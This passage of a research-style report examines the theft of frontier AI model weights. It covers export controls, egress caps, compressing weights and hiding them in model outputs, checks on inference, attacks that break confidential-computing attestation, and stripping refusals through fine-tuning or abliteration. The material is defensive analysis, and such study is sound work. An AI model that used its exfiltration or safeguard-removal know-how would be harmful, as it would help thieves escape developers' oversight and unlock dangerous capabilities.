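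A state short of advanced chips can run a stolen model on chips it already has, as the H20 results show, or on domestic ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT has 144 GB of memory, so eight of them would hold slightly more than eight H200s. The Ascend is far slower than NVIDIA's Rubin chip, with 2 petaflops (thousand trillion calculations a second) of 4-bit computing compared with Rubin's 50. It also uses different software, so a thief would have to adapt a model built for NVIDIA's software.

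Smuggling and renting are the other options. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions persistent claims of a black market and the discovery of B300s in a data centre used by China Telecom. Chinese companies have long rented chips in other Asian countries. A state that rents through a front company gets modern hardware without moving it across a border, but has to put the stolen weights on a machine somebody else controls.

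### What chip export controls change

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from renting advanced chips. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Katten, explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company with headquarters in China or another restricted country. The rule also covers subsidiaries of such companies and customers who train or provide models for them. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the supplier must assume the rule covers them. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also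 need licences, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the number format it uses. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates this to about 330 of NVIDIA's more advanced chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that it equals 750 H100s or H200s. At the benchmark's rates, 750 H200s would run about 1,000 agents, and 330 chips as good as the GB300 would run about 19,000.

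These amounts are small for a company that trains large models, but more than enough for a team of hackers running a stolen one. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so an adversary might also split its rentals among unconnected sites. The rule does little about chips already inside a restricted country.

Export controls have much more effect on very large operations. A million simultaneous agents would need about 17,000 GB300s or, at the benchmark's rate, more than 700,000 H200s. A state could not easily smuggle either quantity or hide it among ordinary rentals. The controls also slow the training of new models. Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report that Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, had delayed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. It also relayed an estimate that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

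The further Chinese laboratories fall behind, the more a stolen American model is worth to them, so export controls make theft more attractive. The controls also limit how widely a thief can use the stolen model.

### The dispute over value

The argument that weights are extremely valuable starts with the cost of developing them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes them as the end product of a developer's whole investment, which is hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier model. It warns that a country that stole them could wipe out years of technological advantage. Measuring value by revenue gives a far higher figure, since *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year.

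Neither revenue nor training cost measures what a stolen model is worth to a thief. Revenue also depends on customers, reputation and enormous numbers of chips, which a thief doesn't get with the weights. The training cost is what an honest competitor would have to spend, but a thief can always download a slightly worse model for free instead. Cloutier and colleagues themselves judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

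Banerjee builds on this alternative, arguing that a thief could not make money by selling access to the model because the developer has more chips and lower costs. The thief could learn the architecture from the weights, but little about how to train the next model. Another state might pay over $100 million for the weights, but Banerjee doubts that they are worth that much if free models are only a couple of months behind.

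Higher computing costs would not necessarily stop a thief from undercutting the developer. SemiAnalysis estimates that a B300 costs a very large cloud company $2.26 an hour and rents for $4.25 at retail, so a thief who rents would pay almost twice as much for computing. But the developer's prices also have to help pay for research, which the thief got for free. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June 2026, and ranked above it for general text. A seller without Anthropic's economies of scale can therefore charge less than Anthropic does. A thief would still struggle to make money, because it would have to compete with cheap legal models like Kimi K3 while hiding from the police.

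Banerjee's argument about research is stronger. A finished model does not contain the experiments that failed or the recipe that worked. The post makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because a thief could question the model about them. A reader replied that current models were probably not trained on such documents. The post does not consider distillation, though, and a rival with its own chips could learn a good deal from unlimited answers without learning how the original was made.

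Banerjee also names two situations in which theft would be worthwhile. In one, the thief removes the safeguards and uses the model for purposes such as mass surveillance or weapons development. In the other, the thief takes an unreleased model that speeds up AI research.

Free models that don't refuse requests already exist. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face under a search term for models altered to stop refusing. So the thief gains the difference between the best closed model and the best open one in whatever dangerous skill the thief wants. That difference is easier to measure than the value of a stolen file.

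### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a delay, meaning the time since a closed model first did as well as the best open one does now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to a general index of AI progress. When Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that a closed model had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the delay had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Other flagship open models were between 71 and 175 days behind at launch.

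Epoch AI makes a similar calculation with its own index. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, compared DeepSeek V4 with American models on nine benchmarks, including two that the developers could not have seen. Two sources cover hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* examined GLM-5.3, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a study by Britain's AI Security Institute.

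| Source | Date | Skills | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | 2026 | Five areas, including hacking | About 8 months |
| AI Security Institute, via Semafor | August 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

The choice of tests probably explains part of the spread. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, on purpose or by accident. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Raschka's three months gives six, which is close to the figures for hacking. The analysis also cautioned that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies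 to host the open models, and a poor host can make a model look worse than it is.

Some of the newest results also rest on little data. CAISI based its first estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, and gave it a wider margin of error than its other estimates. None of these measurements include unreleased models. Raschka noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, in which case someone who could steal those models would be further ahead than the table indicates.

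For released models, the measurements support Banerjee. A thief who took Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 would have had Anthropic's flagship model, but by the end of July anyone could have downloaded a model that ranked above it for general text. That ranking is a poor guide to ability in hacking or weapons research, where the stolen model might have kept its lead for several months longer.

### Which assumptions drive the answer

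The advantage a thief gets from a stolen model depends heavily on timing. Suppose open-weight models match a closed model *g* months after its release, the theft happens *t* months after the release, and the thief needs *s* months to get the model running. The thief then has a better model than the best open-weight one for *g* − *t* − *s* months. If the theft happens before the release, *t* is negative.

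| Case | *g* | *t* | *s* | Months of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, general use | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Released model, hacking | 6.5 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Released model, CAISI's gap | 8 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Unreleased model, general use | 3 | −3 | 1 | 5 |
| Unreleased model, CAISI's gap | 8 | −3 | 1 | 10 |

The one-month setup time assumes that the thief also has the developer's code. A thief who had to work out an unusual architecture from the weights alone could lose the whole advantage before getting the model to produce coherent text. Copying the file slowly would also shorten the advantage, though usually by days or weeks.

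What an adversary can do with a month's lead depends on its purpose. A spy agency trying to break into a few well-defended networks may finish within weeks, and might need only one rack of chips. Someone selling ordinary chatbot access would barely have begun finding customers before a free model caught up. A criminal who can get the same answers through a hijacked account gains little from having the weights, except that nobody can cut off access.

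A stolen model is worth most if it can speed up AI research. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes a laboratory's research five times faster. A thief with five months of advantage could use it to do 25 months of research in that time, which would make the warning about years of lost advantage realistic. But this only holds if a shortage of researchers is limiting the thief's work. A state whose laboratories are already waiting for chips would gain much less, because it could not run the extra experiments.

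## Experiments on copying weights out of a data centre and blocking the copy

RAND's experts disagreed about whether egress limits would stop a theft. One argument for them is that the text a model sends its customers is tiny compared with its weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues assume that an average user receives about ten pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes. A server limited to sending 20 GB a day could still supply about 670,000 such users, but a thief would need 50 days to copy a 1 TB model through it, even using the whole allowance.

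The cap has to cover the whole site, not just each machine. Many servers hold copies of the same popular model, and an intruder who controlled 50 of them could send a different fiftieth of the file from each and finish in a day. But a service that sent 30 kilobytes of text a day to each of 100 million users would send out 3 TB daily, about the size of a leading model's weights. A cap high enough to meet customer demand is therefore weak protection unless the developer can also tell real answers from disguised weights.

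### How long a theft takes

Brown and colleagues assume that the developer inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief has to hide the stolen data inside ordinary-looking answers to accounts that the thief controls. The number of days this takes is

*T* = *M* · *f* / (*E* · *N* · *s*)

Here *M* is the size of the model in bits, and *f* is the fraction of that size left after the thief compresses it. *E* is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the developer has the same chance *p* of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is

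(1 − *p*)^*T*

An egress limit caps *E* · *N* · *s*, the amount of stolen data that can leave each day. With a 1 TB model, a cap of 20 GB a day and a 2% daily chance of detection, the theft takes 50 days and succeeds about 36% of the time. If the thief first shrinks the file to one sixteenth, the theft takes about three days and succeeds 94% of the time. To bring the chance of success back to 36%, the developer would have to lower the cap to 1.25 GB a day or raise the daily chance of detection to about 28%.

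The type of output affects how long a theft would take even more than compression does. The paper's upper estimates of *N* and *s* imply that stealing a model of 1.8 trillion parameters (3.6 TB) through text alone would take more than 16 years without compression. If the average user also received one image a day, it would take about four months, and half an hour of speech a day would cut that to six days. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model from the point where images and audio leave for customers, so that the language model's servers need to send out only text.

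Nobody has measured *p* at a real developer, so the percentages are only illustrations. The formula also treats *p* as constant, although a thief who moves more data is probably easier to notice, and it ignores the computing needed to compress the file on the developer's servers, which the developer might detect. The effect of file size is more certain, because halving the data halves the transfer time at a given cap.

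### How far the weights can shrink

Companies that compress models to run them more cheaply still need the compressed models to work well and quickly, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues tested this approach on two small open-weight models from Alibaba. They compressed each model to several sizes, retrained it, and gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

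| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller than at 16 bits | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed about 14-fold, a ratio the paper rounds up to 16. A leading method designed to make models cheaper to run reduced it to chance accuracy at the same size. The training that repaired the compressed model used a billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of its original training data. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same training, so the ability must have survived in the compressed weights. If the same proportion held for a model that cost $100 million to train, the repair would take about $10,000 of computing, but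 no experiment has shown that it does.

This near-lossless result comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Kimi K3. The exam score also overstates the copy's quality, since the copy was noticeably worse than the original at predicting ordinary web text. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 22 points when compressed 11-fold, but it received only a twentieth as much repair training. The experiment therefore can't show whether larger models are harder to compress or just need more repair training.

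Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to compress, and project that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model might shrink 160-fold. They measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, but did not test whether the compressed model could still do anything useful.

All these ratios start from 16 bits per parameter. For a model already in a 4-bit format, like Kimi K3, compression to 1.15 bits would be only a 3.5-fold reduction. The final size is therefore a better guide to the risk than the ratio. At 1.15 bits, a trillion parameters take up 144 GB whatever the original format, and could be copied out in about a week under a 20 GB daily cap. Until someone repeats the experiment on a large model, a cautious developer would base its cap on a file of that size.

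### Defences built into the weights

Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of changing the weights themselves to make theft harder or easier to trace.

One defence was to train a model so that its weights were harder to compress. The training penalised regular patterns among the weights, because compression exploits them. This made a 1.5-billion-parameter model only 3 to 10% harder to compress. In the worked example, a file 10% larger would add about seven hours to a three-day theft.

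Another defence is to rearrange the model's weights every so often, in ways that don't change its answers. The pieces a thief copies on different days should then not fit together. However, the thief can use standard mathematics to convert the pieces into a common form. The researchers got one layer working again this way with little retraining. They found a whole model much harder to recover, but concluded that the defence was not enough by itself.

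The most promising of the three was a *forensic watermark*, a hidden mark that identifies a stolen copy. The developer makes tiny changes to a copy's weights to record when and where it was in use, for example in a particular data centre. If the copy turns up later, investigators can read the mark to learn where to look for the breach. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one chip. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the mark's raw bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the whole message.

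A thief who followed the paper's own compression method would change the weights far more than the training in the watermark test did. Repairing the compressed model took a billion tokens, about 800 times as much training as in that test, and the compression itself replaces nearly all the numbers. The researchers did not test the watermark against compression or against someone trying to remove it. Investigators also need the stolen file to read the watermark, so it would help if a leaker published the weights or the police seized a server, but not if a foreign intelligence agency ran the model in secret.

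### Checking that answers come from the model

A developer could also look for stolen data hidden in the model's answers. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but a starting number called a *seed* determines the random choices. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore largely reproduce the answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a check for hidden data based on this.

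In this design, a separate verification server takes a random sample of past answers and runs each one through a trusted copy of the model. At every position, it estimates how likely the model was to choose the token that appears there, given the seed. A thief who hides data in an answer has to change some tokens, and most changes will produce tokens the model was unlikely to choose. The server can process a whole answer in one pass, which takes much less computing than generating it token by token.

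The match is never perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. In the team's experiments, about 98% of tokens had only one plausible value. The team also sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times, and about 5% of the points in its answers had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on the team's own machines. A busy commercial service may therefore give a thief more places to hide data than a laboratory test does.

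Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest model, they calculated that a thief who avoided raising alarms could send out less than 0.5% of the information that unchecked answers could carry, which would slow the theft more than 200-fold. This is a worst-case estimate for the developer because it assumes the thief could use every token the check would accept.

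The paper reports the false alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% of tokens in its summary and 0.01% in its list of results. In answers of 500 tokens, a 1% rate would mean about five false alarms per answer, and a 0.01% rate about one in every 20 answers. At either rate, a developer could not investigate every flagged token and would have to look for users or machines with unusually many flags. The researchers left open how best to combine the flags.

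The detection rate depends on how much data the thief sends and how many answers the developer checks, so the paper does not give a single overall figure. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, but the check must still detect the data hidden in it.

If the 200-fold slowdown held for a large model, the three-day theft in the worked example would take about 625 days, and by then a better model would probably be available to download for free. However, the slowdown applies only to a thief who wants to stay hidden. One who doesn't could send the data at full speed and hope to finish before anyone reacted, unless the developer held back each answer until it had passed the check. The check therefore works best with the egress limit, which slows down a thief who doesn't care about being noticed.

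### What the check assumes and leaves out

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the thief fully controls the server that answers customers, but not the verification server, the logs or the choice of which answers to check. Every outgoing message must also match an incoming request. The thief must not be able to choose the random seeds, because they could be used to send signals. The paper is inconsistent on this last point, since an outside attacker can choose seeds in its main threat model but not in its appendix.

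The experiments did not cover speculative decoding, the technique behind the fast H20 results. Some versions of it accept any sufficiently likely token from the small helper model, which could leave more room for hidden data.

The check also covers only the answers that customers receive. It would not catch an engineer's account copying the weights to outside storage, or an intruder who took an encrypted backup and then needed to smuggle out only the small key. It would also miss someone carrying a drive out of the building, signals in the timing of answers, and distillation, since the answers copied in distillation do come from the model.

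Hardware can also leak data by a route that limits on network traffic don't cover. Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, modified a wireless device so that its ordinary Wi-Fi signals also carried a model's weights to a nearby receiver. They could leak the largest model they tried within two hours, but they tried only small models, of the kind that recognise images on portable devices. Each transmission carried one stolen byte, so a 1 TB model would take a trillion transmissions.

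Anthropic, where one of Rinberg's co-authors works, already uses egress limits. Both papers assume that an intruder can read the weights on the server. A developer could also try to prevent that access.

### Keeping weights unreadable while they are in use

A computer has to decrypt a model's weights to run it. Confidential computing, which RAND's SL4 calls for, decrypts them only inside protected hardware, where neither the machine's operating system nor its owner is supposed to be able to read them. Before releasing the decryption key, the developer asks for *attestation*, a signed report showing that the hardware is genuine and runs the approved software. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that each Blackwell chip contains a signing key that never leaves it. The report also has to cover the server's main processor, which uses either Intel's TDX or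 AMD's SEV-SNP for protection.

This could stop a dishonest employee of a cloud company or an intruder who has taken over the operating system, but it cannot stop someone who finds a flaw in the approved software, which has to read the weights to work.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slows AI models by running the same models on one server with the protection on and off. Inference slowed by about 1 to 3% when well configured, but could slow by 30 to 40% with standard software settings. Training slowed by 10 to 13%. They did not test whether the protection works, or measure the harder case of a model too large for one server.

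Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that most inference runs without this protection. Even with it, they write, the hardware on both Blackwell chips and the older Hopper generation controls who may read the GPU's memory but does not encrypt its contents, so someone who could physically probe the memory might recover the weights. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the same about Hopper's H100 but says Blackwell's memory is encrypted. A developer that relies on Blackwell would need to confirm with NVIDIA whether the memory is encrypted.

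CloakLM is a program that scatters the weights across the GPU's memory, so a thief who copied the raw contents would struggle to put them back in order. Its designers aim to make theft harder, not impossible.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

Since late 2025, researchers have broken the main processor's protection several times. This matters for AI chips because NVIDIA's system inherits the security assumptions of the processor it works with, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains.

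In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the data passing between them. An earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The data is encrypted, but the encryption produces recognisable repetitions. The researchers used these to recover a secret key that Intel's attestation depends on from a fully updated machine. They could then pass NVIDIA's attestation while running programs with no protection. The Hacker News (2025) reported the attack in October 2025, weeks after two other attacks.

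For a developer that sends its model to rented servers, a forged report could be worse than a leak. The developer would send the encrypted weights to the thief's machine, accept the report and hand over the key. An egress limit would not help, because the developer itself would have sent the weights.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a smaller device, built from $159 of parts, that someone could install in minutes. It makes the memory discard new data, so the processor keeps using old data as if it were current. On Intel's system, the researchers could read a protected program's memory and forge its attestation. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's system as more limited. Neither this flaw nor the one behind TEE.fail has a simple software fix, and Intel and AMD both say their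 products are not meant to stop physical attacks.

Other attacks need no physical access. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) showed in *Fabricked* that a malicious cloud company could misdirect data inside an AMD processor as it started up. The chip then reported that its protection was on, although it had never set up the table that controls who may read which parts of memory. This let the researchers read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time, according to *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware). AMD issued firmware updates for three generations of processors.

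Those updates did not end the problem. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on AMD's system that again misdirects data inside the processor. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that AMD released one fix in August and planned to send server makers another in December. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a further weakness in AMD chips that run two tasks at once on each core. This setting is common, but operators can turn it off.

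A more basic limitation of attestation is that it checks a machine's software but not its location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers found that an attacker could show a customer a genuine server's report while diverting the connection to a compromised machine. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

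### What protection remains

Confidential computing still makes theft harder for an intruder who breaks in over the internet, because the intruder cannot attach a device to the memory and the developer can install fixes for the known software attacks. Confidential computing offers much less protection against anyone who can touch the server, such as a technician, a supplier who tampers with parts, or a government that orders a data centre to let its agents in.

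Chuang and colleagues recommend checking where a machine is, or giving keys only to specific processors known to be in secure buildings. A developer with its own data centre can do this fairly easily, because it knows which processors it bought. A key extracted from a processor elsewhere would then be useless to a thief. A developer that rents servers has to rely on the cloud company to identify the right machines and keep intruders away from them, even though confidential computing was meant to protect customers from the cloud company.

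## Experiments on safeguards once an adversary holds the weights

Once a thief has a readable copy of a model, the only safeguards left are those the developer built into the weights. Researchers usually test these on open-weight models, which anyone can download and change.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. It learns to refuse requests later, during fine-tuning, from far fewer examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Samyak Jain's team that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model already has. Further fine-tuning can remove that wrapper.

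By 2023, researchers knew that fine-tuning a model on a few harmful examples was enough to remove its refusals, and that fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes did so by accident. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that refusals can be removed without any training. As a model processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers, and one pattern in them largely determines whether it refuses. Someone who holds the weights can edit them to suppress that pattern, and the model then answers requests it would have refused. Engineers call this *abliteration*. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

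*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It covered nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences. For each model and kind of tampering, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful version whose score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge exam, had fallen by no more than a tenth. They graded answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack.

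The limit on lost exam marks matters because a careless attack can badly damage a model's abilities. When the researchers dropped the limit, one model's exam score fell from 59% to 18%. The model complied with dangerous requests but had lost much of the knowledge that would make its answers useful.

In a preliminary test with just 64 harmful examples, larger models were no harder to change. Models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.86 and 0.93, slightly more than their 8-billion-parameter counterparts.

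Removing safeguards doesn't seem to take much skill either. *White Box Attacks on the Best Open Weight Model*, a forum post by someone who had studied AI safety for little more than a month, describes altering Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model, so that it answered a standard set of harmful questions in great detail. This is only one person's experience. However, a thief may not need to repeat the work on an open-weight model, because other people have already published altered copies. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot study that found almost no guardrails left on such copies.

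Nobody has published a copy of a secret model with its safeguards removed, so a thief would have to remove them, unless the stolen file was a version that developers keep for testing, such as the "helpful-only" o3 that OpenAI has used.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

An adversary might also train a model to be better at something dangerous. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how much better such training could make it. Casper and colleagues, writing in March 2026, knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

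Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, considered an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of more than $1 million, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's systems for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward.

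The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did as well as before on general tests. They then trained it separately for biology and for hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and data that included material from specialists. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

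The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, that level means a model could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. The team also compared the biology results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, but did not give those models the same malicious training.

- On four biology tests that OpenAI ran, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three.
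- On four more from SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.
- In hacking, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. The extra training raised its score on professional-level puzzles slightly, by less than the margin of error.
- No model, o3 included, completed any of five simulated network break-ins without hints.

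According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even this training had not brought gpt-oss-120b to the High level in either field, and the company released the model.

The result is much less reassuring about a stolen model. The training removed almost all of gpt-oss's refusals, so OpenAI's case for release rested on how little the model could do without them. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. A thief who applied the same training to that model would have started at High, a level gpt-oss never reached.

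The study also suggests that a developer can get a fair idea of what a thief could do with a stronger model by testing it without refusals and with good tools. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. In hacking, where gpt-oss had never refused the test tasks, extra training helped little, and most of the model's failures were general ones such as poor time management.

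This estimate could still be too low. Wallace and colleagues warned that their training data was limited, their scaffolds were simple, and more pretraining might have added knowledge. A state with its own weapons specialists could supply better data. The hacking results also quickly became outdated, as the Firefox attacks by the free model GLM-5.3 show.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Refusals are so easy to remove that researchers have tried to make them more durable. During training, TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, measures how harmful the model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. SEAM, from 2025, tries to link the model's harmful and harmless abilities so that training it to give harmful answers also damages everything else it can do.

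Defences meant to withstand harmful training tend to do worse when someone other than their inventors tests them. Papers on new defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues found that in outside tests the best defences had lasted only a few hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights based on a batch of examples.

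Hossain and colleagues found that the defence TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 on one 8-billion-parameter model. But even before any attack, the model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro with TAR, compared with about 45% without it. About eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Few customers would accept such a model. The team rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and none reliably withstood the full range of attacks.

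The rebuilt defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. One defence, Booster, cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 after the team tuned it for this attack. That could help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, where it can limit what they do. A thief has no such limits, and against the full-strength attack the score was at least 0.82 with either of the two defences the team tuned.

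TAR and SEAM assume the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried abliteration instead. The table gives the share of harmful requests from three standard sets that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered before and after abliteration.

| Added safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
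|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection because it relies on making an attacker's training backfire, and the edit involves no training. TAR gave more protection, although the paper reports two figures for it on HarmBench, 33% and 77%, from what it describes as the same search.

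These percentages count a request as answered if any of up to 96 edited versions of the model answered it. Someone with the weights can make as many versions as they like, and ten well-chosen ones achieved about 85% of the full effect on average. Kuo and colleagues also built a defence against this kind of editing, and it reduced the success rates by 10 to 20%.

They argue that all these defences suppress refusals' failure modes while leaving the dangerous knowledge in the model, where another attack can reach it.

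### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning about dangerous biology by filtering their training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. Before training, software searched the documents for terms connected with the subject. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, between 8 and 9% of the total. With another filter, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

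The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The models still did poorly on questions about the subject. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't give them the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the other safeguards.

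This is the best result so far for any built-in safeguard, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $145 at $4.25 per chip per hour, the retail rent for a newer B300. The same training on a model that needed 100 times as much computation per token would cost about $14,500, still less than a month's rent for one server of eight B300s. The attack used only about 0.06% as much text as the original training, so a state could afford to train on much more. Choosing and finding the right text may be harder than paying for the chips, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be.

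Filtering training data fails as a safeguard when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When they put the relevant summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

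How much this weakness matters depends on who has the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues note that experts are better than novices at finding such passages, and that the same may be true of models, but they knew of no test of this in large models. Filtering therefore probably protects best against an amateur who doesn't know what to look for. A state laboratory with its own biologists could supply the documents and judge the answers.

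Filtering gave less encouraging results for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The company filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Halving a dataset still leaves a model plenty to learn from, so the result may reflect the weakness of this filtering more than the limits of filtering in general.

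Both studies used tests of knowledge as a proxy for the real danger. A model can score 46% on the public test that O'Brien and colleagues started from just by always choosing the longest answer. They removed the questions that other models could guess without reading them, and added a format that didn't show the possible answers together. Even with these changes, a model that scores low might still be useful in a laboratory.

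### Models that need a secret key

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers with good reason to want it. A lock could keep the knowledge in the weights but let only people with a key use it.

In early versions, the key was a password that the user typed into the prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that a few examples were enough to train a model to show its locked abilities without the password.

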